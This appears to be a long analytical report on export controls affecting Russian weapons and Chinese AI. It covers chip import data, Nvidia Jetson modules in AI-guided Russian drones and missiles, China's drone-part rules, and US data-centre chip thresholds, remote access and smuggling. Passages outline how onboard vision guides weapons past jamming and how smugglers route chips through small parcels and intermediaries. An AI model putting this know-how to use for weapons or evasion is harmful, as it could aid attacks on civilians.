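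But a customs code describes what a part is, not how well it performs, so a chip for a washing machine may have the same code as one for a missile. Using these codes avoids arguments about thresholds, but exporters must then judge their customers. A company that sells small batches of cheap chips to many buyers may spend more on checking the buyers than it earns from the sales. Hayes adds that many of the simpler parts come from countries outside the scheme.

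### Volumes, routes and prices

Before the invasion, Russia bought its Tier 1 chips mainly from the Netherlands. Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026) found in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, a study for the KSE Institute at the Kyiv School of Economics, that these purchases jumped from about $20 million a month in 2021 to $63 million that December, which looks like stockpiling. After the invasion, Russia's total imports of priority goods fell to well under half their earlier average. Chinese supplies began to fill the gap by late 2022, but the total never fully recovered in these figures.

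Other estimates show a much smaller lasting effect. KSE Institute's *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024) puts Russia's imports of priority battlefield goods at $8.77 billion in the first ten months of 2023, only 10% below the pre-sanctions level. FREE Policy Briefs, summarising work by the think tank Bruegel, gives $12.5 billion for the whole year, a fall of 2%.

The estimates differ largely because they use different data. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics in 2022, so the 2026 study adds up what other countries report selling to it. Risinger and colleagues acknowledge that this misses some trade, especially goods that a company in one country sells through another. The 2024 study belongs to a line of KSE research that used records of individual shipments into Russia. Those records are the better guide to 2023, and they suggest that Russia had recovered most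 of its supply by then, at least by dollar value. They are incomplete for later years, so it is uncertain how far imports have fallen since.

Russia can face a shortage of parts even when its import spending is unchanged, because higher prices mean the same money buys fewer parts. If it spent 10% less and paid 40% more for each part (the 40% is hypothetical), it would get 0.9 / 1.4, or about 64%, of the parts it got before.

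Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) tried to measure this price rise in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, the next edition of the study. In 2025 Russia paid Chinese suppliers about four times what their other customers paid, a premium of about 300%. Compared with world prices, though, Russia's premium across all its suppliers stayed below 50% for most of the war. Both figures can be true because they use different baselines. To take invented numbers, if China charges most customers $1 for a part, the world average is $3 and Russia pays $4, the premium is 300% by the first measure and 33% by the second.

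The larger figure is a poor measure of what the controls cost Russia. A single customs code covers cheap and expensive products, and Russian factories may be buying the expensive ones. Russia already paid a premium for Chinese goods in 2021, and Risinger and Hilgenstock do not claim that the controls caused the rest. Even a real fourfold price might not matter much. If electronics make up 10% of a drone's cost, then by the formula given earlier, quadrupling their price makes the drone 30% more expensive, and a 40% rise adds only 4%.

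Computer-controlled machine tools give firmer evidence of market power. Russia used to buy nearly all of them from countries that now restrict sales. It turned to China, where the price premium rose quickly and settled near 300%. But this was the only tier in which Russia's imports grew during the war, so the controls made the tools more expensive but didn't stop Russia from buying them.

China's share of Russia's priority imports rose from 25–30% before the war to 75–85%. For processors and some other chips, however, Hong Kong replaced the lost Western supplies, and Risinger and Hilgenstock suspect that many of the chips it sends are Western ones passing through. The KSE researchers found little sign of large-scale diversion through Russia's customs union with its neighbours.

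India provides the clearest evidence that enforcement can close a route. Its monthly sales of Tier 3 electronics to Russia rose from no more than about $10 million in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024, then fell to $7 million in September. In July, the US Treasury had reportedly warned India's banks that they risked penalties for handling such trade. The timing is consistent with the warning having caused the fall, and banks have more to lose from penalties than a small trading company does. But some of the trade may have moved elsewhere, so Russia may have lost fewer parts than the 95% fall suggests.

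### Chinese substitutes

Russia has also replaced Western parts with Chinese ones. By May 2026 Chinese components made up 65% of the foreign electronics identified in the Geran-2, Russia's version of the Shahed, according to Shumlianskyi. In April 2025 dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, reported that Ukrainian intelligence had found a Chinese chip at the centre of a Russian jam-resistant antenna. Western governments require export licences for such antennas, but Russia could get the chip from a country outside their controls.

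The newer Geran-4 and Geran-5 still have mostly American electronics, so the shift from Western to Chinese parts has not been steady. Their designers may have needed performance that Chinese chips did not offer, or used chips they already knew. A Chinese company builds both drones' flight computers for the Russian drone factory at Alabuga, using Western chips. A Western exporter in that supply chain may see only an order from a Chinese electronics company.

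### The weapons that nobody can count

Russia still gets enough parts to make drones in large numbers. Hayes cites an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, that Alabuga built at least 4,700 Shahed-type drones between January and August 2024, or almost 600 a month. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Sustaining War Machine Despite Western Sanctions* cites a finding by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that Russia's arms industry grew after sanctions began.

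A rough calculation shows why lower imports did not prevent this. CAR documented about 100 components per Shahed-type drone, so 4,700 drones need about 470,000. If each component cost $100 on average (an assumed figure that is probably too high), the total would be $47 million. In 2023, Russia imported priority goods at a rate of about $7 billion every eight months. Even if controls cut that by 90%, the remaining $700 million would be about 15 times the cost of the drones' parts. To limit production, a control would have to create a shortage of a specific part that the factory could not replace.

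Foreign parts in wreckage show that some parts got past the controls, but not how many were stopped, because investigators can examine only weapons that were built. The parts therefore don't establish that the controls failed. Suppose Russia wants to build 10,000 drones, each of which needs a foreign chip, and the controls limit it to 4,000. Every wreck will still contain a foreign chip, just as it would if the controls had had no effect. CAR also warns that its teams see only some of the recovered weapons, and that these are often badly damaged.

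Output figures are also weak evidence of whether the controls worked, because Russia has greatly increased its arms spending and production could rise even if the controls held it back. KSE Institute's *Russian import of critical components* (June 2023) concluded that the controls were reducing Russia's ability to make armoured vehicles, artillery and missiles, although production continued. This is plausible so soon after imports collapsed, but it depends on an estimate of what Russia would have made without the controls.

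The most direct test would compare a factory's planned and actual output and identify which delays came from missing parts. Without factory records, researchers could compare parts that governments restricted on a certain date with similar parts they did not restrict, and check whether prices, delivery times and quantities diverged afterwards. If date codes showed that the usual gap between a part's manufacture and its use in a weapon grew from three months to twelve after a crackdown, that would be good evidence of delay, provided investigators compared similar parts and weapons.

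Such comparisons are getting harder. In November 2026 Russia's security service classified data on foreign components in Russian weapons, according to Militarnyi's *FSB Russia Classifies Data on Foreign Components in Russian Weapons* (2026). Outsiders will therefore depend even more on wreckage and other countries' trade figures.

### China's controls on drone parts

China can restrict parts that both armies need. Since September 2023 it has required export licences for certain drone engines, infrared cameras and radio equipment, and it revised the list in 2024. On 5 August 2026 it began a strict case-by-case review of listed drones and parts bound for the United States (张, 2026, *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to US*).

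A broader revision followed on 19 October. DIGITIMES's *China tightens drone export controls, extending restrictions to critical components, technologies* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry, the customs administration and military authorities issued it jointly, to take effect on 18 November. It covers certain engines, specially designed autopilots, onboard radios, electric motors and their electronic speed controllers. Militarnyi's *China to Tighten Export Controls on Drone Engines, Autopilots and Communication Systems* (2026) gives the thresholds for motors as at least 48 volts, 3 kilowatts and 3 kilowatts per kilogram, and a speed of up to 3,000 revolutions per minute. If a motor has to meet all of these to need a licence, the rule covers motors for large drones but not those in most small attack quadcopters, which are less powerful and spin much faster.

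Exporters must also tell customs officials who will use the goods and for what, and they face penalties if the goods are used for anything else. China has combined performance thresholds with an end-use control, much as the United States did for thermal cameras. However, Vivdych (2026) stresses in *Licensed, not banned* that the government can still approve sales. The effect on each army therefore depends on which licences Chinese officials grant.

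China's tighter export controls on drone parts may hinder Russia less than Ukraine. The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Russia obtained nearly 90% of its sanctioned critical technology from China, up from 80% a year earlier. Militarnyi expects that Russia could get components with Beijing's approval, while Ukraine might face delays, inspections and higher costs. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, welcomed the rules because the list includes engines used in Geran drones, though he said some critical components remained outside it. Russia has already partly adapted to any limit on complete engines, since Alabuga now assembles engines for its newer drones from Chinese parts.

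Ukrainian drone makers also depend on Chinese parts. Hood's *Ukraine's Drone War Exposes An Uncomfortable Reliance On China* describes a waiver of EU procurement rules that reflects this dependence. The waiver lets Kyiv buy Chinese drone components, according to CNA's *Europe's race to arm Ukraine* (2026). Some Chinese goods also reach Ukraine through companies in Poland and the Czech Republic, which will now have to name the final user when they order a listed part. It is too soon to tell from trade data whether the November rules have reduced the supply of parts to either army.

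## Can chip controls keep AI guidance out of drones and missiles?

Both armies in Ukraine jam radio links and satellite signals, so a drone that depends on either may never reach its target. Some Russian weapons therefore carry a small AI computer that runs a trained model on images from the weapon's own camera. Ukrainian investigators have repeatedly found that this computer is a Jetson, which the American chip company Nvidia makes for robots and which sells for a few hundred dollars. Export controls have not kept these boards out of Russia, and a performance threshold low enough to stop them would also cover phones. Enforcement against their suppliers can probably still delay weapons makers and raise their costs, especially for those making the cheapest drones.

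### What the computer does in a weapon

The pilot of an ordinary small attack drone watches its video and steers it by radio. Jamming can cut the radio link, and hills or buildings often weaken it as the drone descends. With onboard vision, the pilot marks a target while the link works, and software then tracks the target from image to image and steers the drone towards it. If the link fails 500 m from the target and the drone flies at 30 m/s (invented figures), the software has to steer for about 17 seconds. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The New York Times, locking on to a target for the final approach was until recently the only large-scale use of machine vision in the war.

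Software can also recognise objects. Engineers train a model on many labelled pictures until it can pick out, say, a lorry in a new image. If the weapon steers towards whatever the model recognises, nobody has to choose the exact target.

The camera can also replace satellite navigation. The computer finds its position by matching the ground below to stored images of the terrain. Like a satellite fix, each match keeps inertial errors from accumulating. With an accelerometer bias of one thousandth of gravity, a match every ten seconds limits the error added between matches to about half a metre, plus the error of the match itself. Fog, snow and open water make matches harder to find.

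The United States came to prefer jamming to degrading GPS worldwide. Jamming gives weapon designers a strong reason to stop relying on radio signals, and a camera and a computer can guide a weapon without them.

### Why a small computer is enough

Training a model takes far more computing than running it, and it happens before the weapon is built. The computer on board only has to run the finished model, and a model that recognises a few kinds of object is small. As a round figure, such a model needs about 10 billion arithmetic operations per image. At 30 images a second, that comes to

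10 billion × 30 = 0.3 trillion operations per second

*NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* (Leong, 2026) identified the board in one Russian missile as a Jetson Orin NX, which can perform up to 157 trillion operations per second, about 500 times the figure above. Real programs reach only a fraction of a chip's rated speed, but this board would still be more than fast enough. Engineers can train a model this small on a good gaming computer, so restrictions on data-centre chips do little to prevent it.

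The table compares the Orin NX with Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip. Both speeds are Nvidia's highest ratings for calculations with 8-bit numbers.

| | Jetson Orin NX | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 157 trillion | 3,958 trillion |
| Memory | 16 GB | 80 GB |
| Maximum power | 40 W | 700 W |
| Approximate price | Several hundred dollars | $34,000, including a share of the server |

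The H100 price is an estimate based on a shipment described in TechSpot's *At least $108 million in Nvidia hardware has reached Russia* (2026). In 2024 an Indian pharmaceutical company sent Russia 1,111 servers worth about $300 million, or about $270,000 each, and 998 of them contained H100s. Dividing the price per server by eight, the usual number of H100s in such a server, gives about $34,000 per chip.

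The small computer therefore offers at least as many operations per dollar. The extra money for a data-centre chip mostly buys faster memory and connections that let thousands of chips work on one model, which a drone does not need.

### What investigators found in Russian weapons

In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence published details of the V2U, a small attack drone that Russia was using in the Sumy region. Odessa Journal's *Ukraine exposes Russian V2U drone tech and supply chain* reports that it can search for and select targets by itself. Its computer was a Leetop A203, a Chinese product built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin module. iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV* puts the module's price at $249. The drone also seemed to be adapted to resist Ukrainian jamming, according to cUAS Hub's *Ukraine reveals AI-guided Russian drone built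 with foreign components*.

That month investigators also found a Jetson in a Shahed that had a camera and video guidance. The War & Sanctions database entry *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001* (2025) identifies the Jetson as a developer kit, the retail version that Nvidia sells to students and engineers. The drone's builders may have been experimenting, or may have found the kit easier to buy than loose modules.

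In August 2026 the Jetson turned up in a more expensive weapon, the S-71M Monochrome, a missile that Russian combat aircraft launch from up to 300 km away. Markings showed that the module dated from March 2025, three years after Nvidia stopped selling directly to Russia. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) says only that the part "may indicate" the use of AI. That caution is sensible, because a general-purpose computer could do other jobs in a missile, and only the module's software would show whether it runs AI.

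Ukraine's public database listed more than 6,000 components in November 2026, nine of them Nvidia's. Jackson (2026), in *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*, reports that the nine came from seven kinds of weapon, including the V2U, S-71M, Shahed and Lancet. Jackson warns that the database counts records, not weapons. One record may represent a single prototype or thousands of drones, so the low count doesn't show that Nvidia's modules are rare.

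### The Molniya drones

The New York Times reported in August 2026 on Molniya drones that Russia had been testing against the city of Zaporizhzhia since May. On 6 July one of them exploded near a petrol station and killed three people. Ukrainian specialists believe an operator sent the drone to the station and its software then chose what to hit there, probably propane tanks. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) notes that experts called it the first documented case of such a Russian weapon killing civilians.

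Investigators gave several reasons for thinking that no human controlled the final attack. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the half-dozen flying together was transmitting. These facts rule out a pilot steering by radio, but they would also fit a drone that flies to a programmed position. The drone's computer, which the Russians had not encrypted, provided better evidence. Ukrainian specialists said they found terrain images on it and code listing the kinds of object the system could recognise and attack.

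The Times' reporters photographed Nvidia modules in the wreckage of two other drones, but their article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. The account of that attack therefore depends mainly on Ukrainian officials and experts. It is likely to be true because it is consistent with the evidence from the other drones, but proving it in court would probably require examining the code.

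The drone also missed its target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that it failed to get around a nearby building. Recognising a tank in a picture is easier than flying safely to it through a city, and a faster chip might not have helped the drone avoid the building.

Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the modules were Jetson Orins. It denied selling them in Russia and said it could not track each device after sale. OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile* quotes the company as saying that "pre-owned Jetsons are available through many reseller channels". Resale is a plausible explanation for a few kits, but a less convincing one for how a factory would obtain thousands of matching modules.

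### How much Nvidia hardware reached Russia

On 5 December 2026 the Finnish public broadcaster Yle reported, based on customs records, that Russian companies had bought more than €100 million worth of Nvidia products since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They bought from more than 300 sellers, most of which appeared in the records only once. Nearly 80 of the sellers have been on American or European Union sanctions lists. Most of the goods were already under sanctions when shipped. Some of the Russian buyers supply the arms industry directly.

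The sellers came from China, Thailand, Serbia and the United Arab Emirates, among other places. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips* describes two Finnish companies that dealt with the same St Petersburg firm, which is under EU sanctions. The head of one faces charges of violating sanctions. The owner of the other, which appears in the documents as a logistics intermediary, says the company broke no rules and that customs authorities cleared its shipments.

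Yle's total covers all Nvidia products, not only weapon parts, so much of it may be graphics cards and data-centre equipment. It also seems to leave out a great deal, since the 2024 Indian shipment alone was worth nearly three times as much. The most likely explanation is that the servers in that shipment were Dell-branded, and a search for Nvidia's name would miss the chips inside them.

Even a tiny share of this trade could supply many weapons. If 1% of €100 million were spent on AI computer modules at €500 each (the share and the price are both assumptions), Russia would have 2,000 of them. If smuggling quadrupled the price, it would have 500. Customs totals therefore cannot show whether Russia is short of these modules.

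Jackson cites an earlier Reuters report that about $17.6 million of Nvidia goods, including the Jetson TX2, an older module, entered Russia through Hong Kong companies between August and December 2023. That is about $3.5 million a month, nearly twice the average rate implied by Yle's total. The trade may have slowed since then, or the later records may be less complete.

### Which modules need a licence

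Since 2022 American law has required a licence to send Russia almost any electronics of this kind, whatever their performance. Sales to most other countries depend on a threshold. A rule of October 2023 set it, for chips not intended for data centres, at a score of 4,800, which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers used. For the Orin NX,

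157 × 8 = 1,256

The true score is about half that, because Nvidia's rating counts a shortcut that the rule excludes. The module is therefore far below the threshold, and an exporter can normally send it to a distributor in Hong Kong without a licence, unless the exporter knows the buyer or use is forbidden. The sale becomes illegal when someone forwards the module to Russia.

Governments could lower the threshold, but one low enough to prevent onboard vision would also cover most recent phones and many cars and security cameras. The AI processor in Apple's iPhone 15 Pro, released in 2023, performs 35 trillion operations per second, more than 100 times the approximate rate needed to recognise objects in video.

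A built-in limit would not keep AI guidance out of drones and missiles either. A satellite receiver measures its own speed, so its maker can design it to stop working at 600 m/s. But an AI computer receives images and returns the positions of objects in them, and that calculation is much the same in a warehouse robot as in a weapon.

This leaves controls on buyers. In February 2024 the Council of the EU added 27 organisations to its list of those supporting Russia's arms industry, including some outside Russia because of the importance of electronic components. Such lists work only if sellers respect them. For Nordsint's *Gone fishing* (2026), a joint investigation with The Insider, a reporter posed as a Russian customer and told Chinese companies that he or she wanted drone components for military use. The investigation found a network of companies still willing to sell them, despite China's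 own export controls.

### What losing the best module would cost

Chinese companies make comparable products. Huawei's Atlas 200 module performs 22 trillion operations per second, and Rockchip's RK3588, a cheaper general-purpose chip, performs 6 trillion. Both are slower than the Orin NX but perform well over 0.3 trillion. China could restrict these products, as it has restricted drone engines, but the United States cannot do so alone.

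To switch chips, engineers who wrote their software with Nvidia's tools would still have to adapt it and test it again in flight. A slower computer may also have to work with smaller images. Halving an image's rows and columns cuts the computing to about a quarter but, as with thermal cameras, also roughly halves the distance at which the software can recognise an object. Recognising the target later leaves the drone less time to correct its course.

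The V2U is weak evidence that designers care about the difference. Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* reports that the drone's foreign parts were mainly Chinese, yet its builders chose a computer with an Nvidia module. They may have wanted the module's speed or familiar software, or it may have been easy to get.

There is no public evidence that a shortage of AI computers has delayed a Russian weapon or made it worse. The S-71M's module was 17 months old when Ukraine announced the find, while the Chinese part in a Shahed was three months old. This difference doesn't establish a shortage, because nobody outside Russia knows when the factory installed the module, and a new missile may spend a long time in development. Investigators have found Nvidia parts, mostly from the Jetson family, in at least eight kinds of weapon, counting the Molniya. This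 suggests that Russian designers expect to keep getting them.

### Is enforcement still worthwhile?

Small AI computers do badly on the five conditions for a successful component control. A weapon can attack a building without one by flying to known coordinates. A pilot can also avoid jamming by steering a drone over an optical fibre that unwinds behind it, though the fibre limits its range. Only a weapon that must find or follow a target without a link to an operator needs onboard vision. Many companies outside the controlling countries make these computers, performance does not separate dangerous computers from harmless ones, and diversion is hard to see among hundreds of small sellers. Substitutes already exist, and only the work of adapting software slows their adoption.

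The best argument for enforcement is that the ban on sales to Russia already exists, and applying it more firmly puts little burden on honest buyers. Price also matters more here than it did for satellite receivers in cruise missiles. If a drone with an assumed price of $2,000 contains a $250 module, tripling the module's price makes the drone 25% more expensive, and a budget for 1,000 drones buys only 800. The same increase adds just 0.1% to the price of a $500,000 cruise missile, so raising module prices mainly limits the cheap weapons that an army wants in large numbers.

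Delay can also be valuable, because jamming methods change quickly in this war. A team that spends three months moving its software to another chip has less time to counter the latest jammer. If supply is unreliable, the team may have to maintain versions of the software for several computers at once.

However, Russia needs few modules compared with the civil market. A factory that built 600 drones a month and put a Jetson in each would need 7,200 modules a year. Three hundred sellers could supply them by sending one parcel of 24 each. TechSpot reported in 2025 that smugglers labelled the goods as consumer gadgets and sent small parcels through shell companies in Hong Kong, China, Singapore and Turkey. If a company ships only once, adding it to a sanctions list afterwards doesn't stop the next company from shipping.

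Enforcement is therefore more likely to work against the distributors that supply such sellers and the firms, like Leetop, that build modules into finished computers. There are fewer of them, and they have continuing business to lose. Nvidia has said that it will cut off any distributor that breaks American export law, but it can do so only if it learns which one sold the module. It could require distributors to record the serial number and first buyer of each module in a bulk order. That would not stop resale, but investigators who recovered a module with a readable serial number could trace it to its first buyer.

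## Can controls on data-centre chips hold back the most capable AI?

A drone needs one small AI computer, but a company training a leading AI model needs tens of thousands of data-centre chips at once. Those chips are expensive and very few companies can make them, so controls on them are more likely to work than controls on receivers or thermal cameras. American restrictions in place since October 2022 have probably left Chinese developers with much less computing power than their American rivals. Yet Chinese models trail the best American ones by only months. Smuggling, computers rented abroad and reversals in American policy have all weakened the controls, and in 2026 the Chinese government kept out chips that the American government was willing to let companies sell.

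### Why leading models need so many chips

Engineers measure a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. For a leading model of 2025, 5 × 10²⁶ is a reasonable round figure. Nvidia's H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and training runs typically achieve about 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. A single chip would therefore need

5 × 10²⁶ / 4 × 10¹⁴ = 1.25 × 10¹² seconds

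which is about 40,000 years. A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish in about 145 days. At the earlier estimate of $34,000 per chip, including a share of the server, the cluster would cost $3.4 billion. Tripling the price of a satellite receiver added 0.1% to the cost of a cruise missile, but tripling the price of these chips would add $6.8 billion to the cost of the cluster. Companies also need chips to run the finished model, and a popular model can occupy more of them than its training did.

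The supply chain depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply nearly all the fast memory. By contrast, even an old guide to missile parts listed makers of controlled accelerometers in 13 countries. A large cluster is also hard to hide, since 100,000 H100s draw up to 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Individual servers are easier to hide, because each holds eight chips and fits in a crate.

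### How the threshold works

The score calculated earlier for the Jetson Orin NX is officially called total processing performance (TPP). It is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. Multiplying by the length keeps the score the same whichever kind of number the maker advertises. The H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so it scores 989 × 16 = 15,824. With 8-bit numbers, and without the shortcut that the rule excludes, it performs 1,979 trillion and scores 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, a small difference that comes from rounding.

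The 2022 rule used a looser version of this measure. Companies complained that the rule did not define an "operation", and BIS agreed, adopting TPP and a fixed method of counting operations in 2023. The table gives the TPP of six Nvidia chips, for which the main threshold is 4,800.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory speed (GB/s) | Speed of links to other chips (GB/s) |
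|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 2,039 | 600 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 2,039 | 400 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 3,350 | 900 |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 3,350 | 400 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 900 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 4,800 | 900 |

The A100 is 4% above the threshold, the H100 is more than three times above it, and the H20 is at about half.

TPP leaves out memory, which matters a great deal for running models. To write each new fragment of a word, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory. If the weights take up 40 GB (an invented figure), an H100 can read them 84 times a second and an H20 100 times. The H20 is therefore a poor chip for training but a good one for answering a single user. (When many users share a chip, one reading of the weights serves all of them, and the H100's faster arithmetic counts again.)

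The score also covers only one chip at a time. In arithmetic throughput alone, about 670,000 H20s equal 100,000 H100s. Buying and powering that many H20s would be very expensive, so the threshold still hinders a large buyer, but it does not rule anything out.

One company objected that the rule controlled an entire computer because of a single chip inside, much as the QRS-11 gyroscope had subjected Boeing's airliners to control. BIS replied that the comparison was wrong because the chip changes what the computer can do. That is a fair answer for an AI server, whose purpose is to run its chips, whereas an airliner would do the same job with a different backup instrument.

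### Chips designed to pass the test

Under the 2022 rule, exporting a chip to China required a licence only if the chip scored 4,800 or more on the rule's measure of processing performance and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. Nvidia kept the processing performance of the A100 and H100 the same, slowed their links to 400 GB/s, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800.

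The slower links were in effect a built-in limit, but a weak one. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers wrote software that made better use of the links, and the company put the cost of the final training run at only $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the test of link speed and added one for "performance density", which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Dropping the link test was enough to cover the A800 and H800, because both have a TPP above 4,800, though Export Compliance Daily reported that officials expected the density test to capture them. The density test matters because, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, it prevents companies from using a larger number of smaller chips. A chip with a TPP of at least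 1,600 now needs a licence if its density is 5.92 or more, just below the A100's of about 6.0.

A second, lower tier begins at a TPP of 2,400 for chips of moderate density. Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, has a TPP of 2,368, which is 1.3% below that threshold. Thresholds seem to encourage manufacturers to design products that fall just below them, as with the 384 × 288 thermal cameras just under the limit of 111,000 pixels. However, the H20 is much worse for training than the H800, so the 2023 revision did have some effect.

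When companies asked for longer notice, BIS answered that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to build up stocks. The year in which Nvidia could legally sell the H800 also gave them time to stockpile.

### The rules in December 2026

In April 2025 the Trump administration halted sales of the H20 to China, then let them resume three months later (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In January 2026 it also opened the way for sales of the H200, whose TPP is nearly seven times as high.

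The January rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips going to China that have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 qualifies easily. So does AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, which suggests that officials chose the limit with that chip in mind. Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000 and does not qualify. To get a licence, an exporter must meet several conditions:

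- Total shipments of the product to China may not exceed half of the number shipped to American customers.
- The sales may not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples to confirm their performance.
- The buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use.

Under the rule, BIS can consider a Chinese company's application for H200s in China on its merits but, oddly, still presumes that it will deny the same company H200s for a data centre in Malaysia.

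The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. But deliveries were still negligible in July, according to Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story. That is about 80,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each. Washington had approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and had imposed a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States.

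On 17 November Nvidia said that it had stopped these shipments, but did not explain why. The Chinese government had been restricting imports to reduce the country's dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 H200s were reportedly sitting in Hong Kong because it had not approved them for the mainland. Their combined TPP equals that of six clusters like the one in the example above. In late 2026, the Chinese government was therefore keeping more H200s out of Chinese data centres than the American government was.

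### Renting instead of buying

A company that cannot buy a chip can rent time on one in another country. This was generally legal until November 2026. The US Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A customer in Shanghai could therefore use thousands of H100s in Malaysia without anyone exporting a chip to China.

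The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed this on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts. It also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, unless the buyer belongs to an American company. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers on this scale have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

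"Significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Operators have to add up sites that they run as a single linked system. In H100s, the limit is

12,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP. The same run would take about 153 days on 758 chips. The limit therefore allows a model like V3 to be trained slowly, but a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take more than 50 years. The limit seems sensible if the aim is to restrict only the most advanced models, though it will need revision as training becomes more efficient.

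The rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect. It also came late, since Chinese companies had four years to build their businesses around rented chips. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the House of Representatives has passed a bill that would extend export controls to remote access.

### Smuggling

The best-known public estimate of chip smuggling comes from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In 2025 it estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range reflects how little outsiders know about the smuggling. If one company had 140,000 H100s, they would make a cluster larger than the one in the example, but the smuggled chips are spread across many buyers.

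Court cases give firmer figures for single schemes. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. In March 2026 the department charged three people with illegally diverting $2.5 billion of American servers and AI technology to China, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's summary of an NBC report. If the servers cost $34,000 per chip, that is about 74,000 chips. No jury has yet ruled on the March charges, but a single case of that size would make the low end of the think tank's range look implausible for later years.

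The largest suspected channel is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. At the same assumed price, $12 billion would pay for about 350,000 chips. Unlike diversion, renting Chinese customers access over the internet to chips that stayed in Malaysia broke no American rule at the time.

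In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement that the company's advanced chips had been smuggled to China. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards. He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026).

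Senators of both parties were unconvinced. Some accused Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang of lying about sales in China (CBS News, *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, demanded that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). The committee also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

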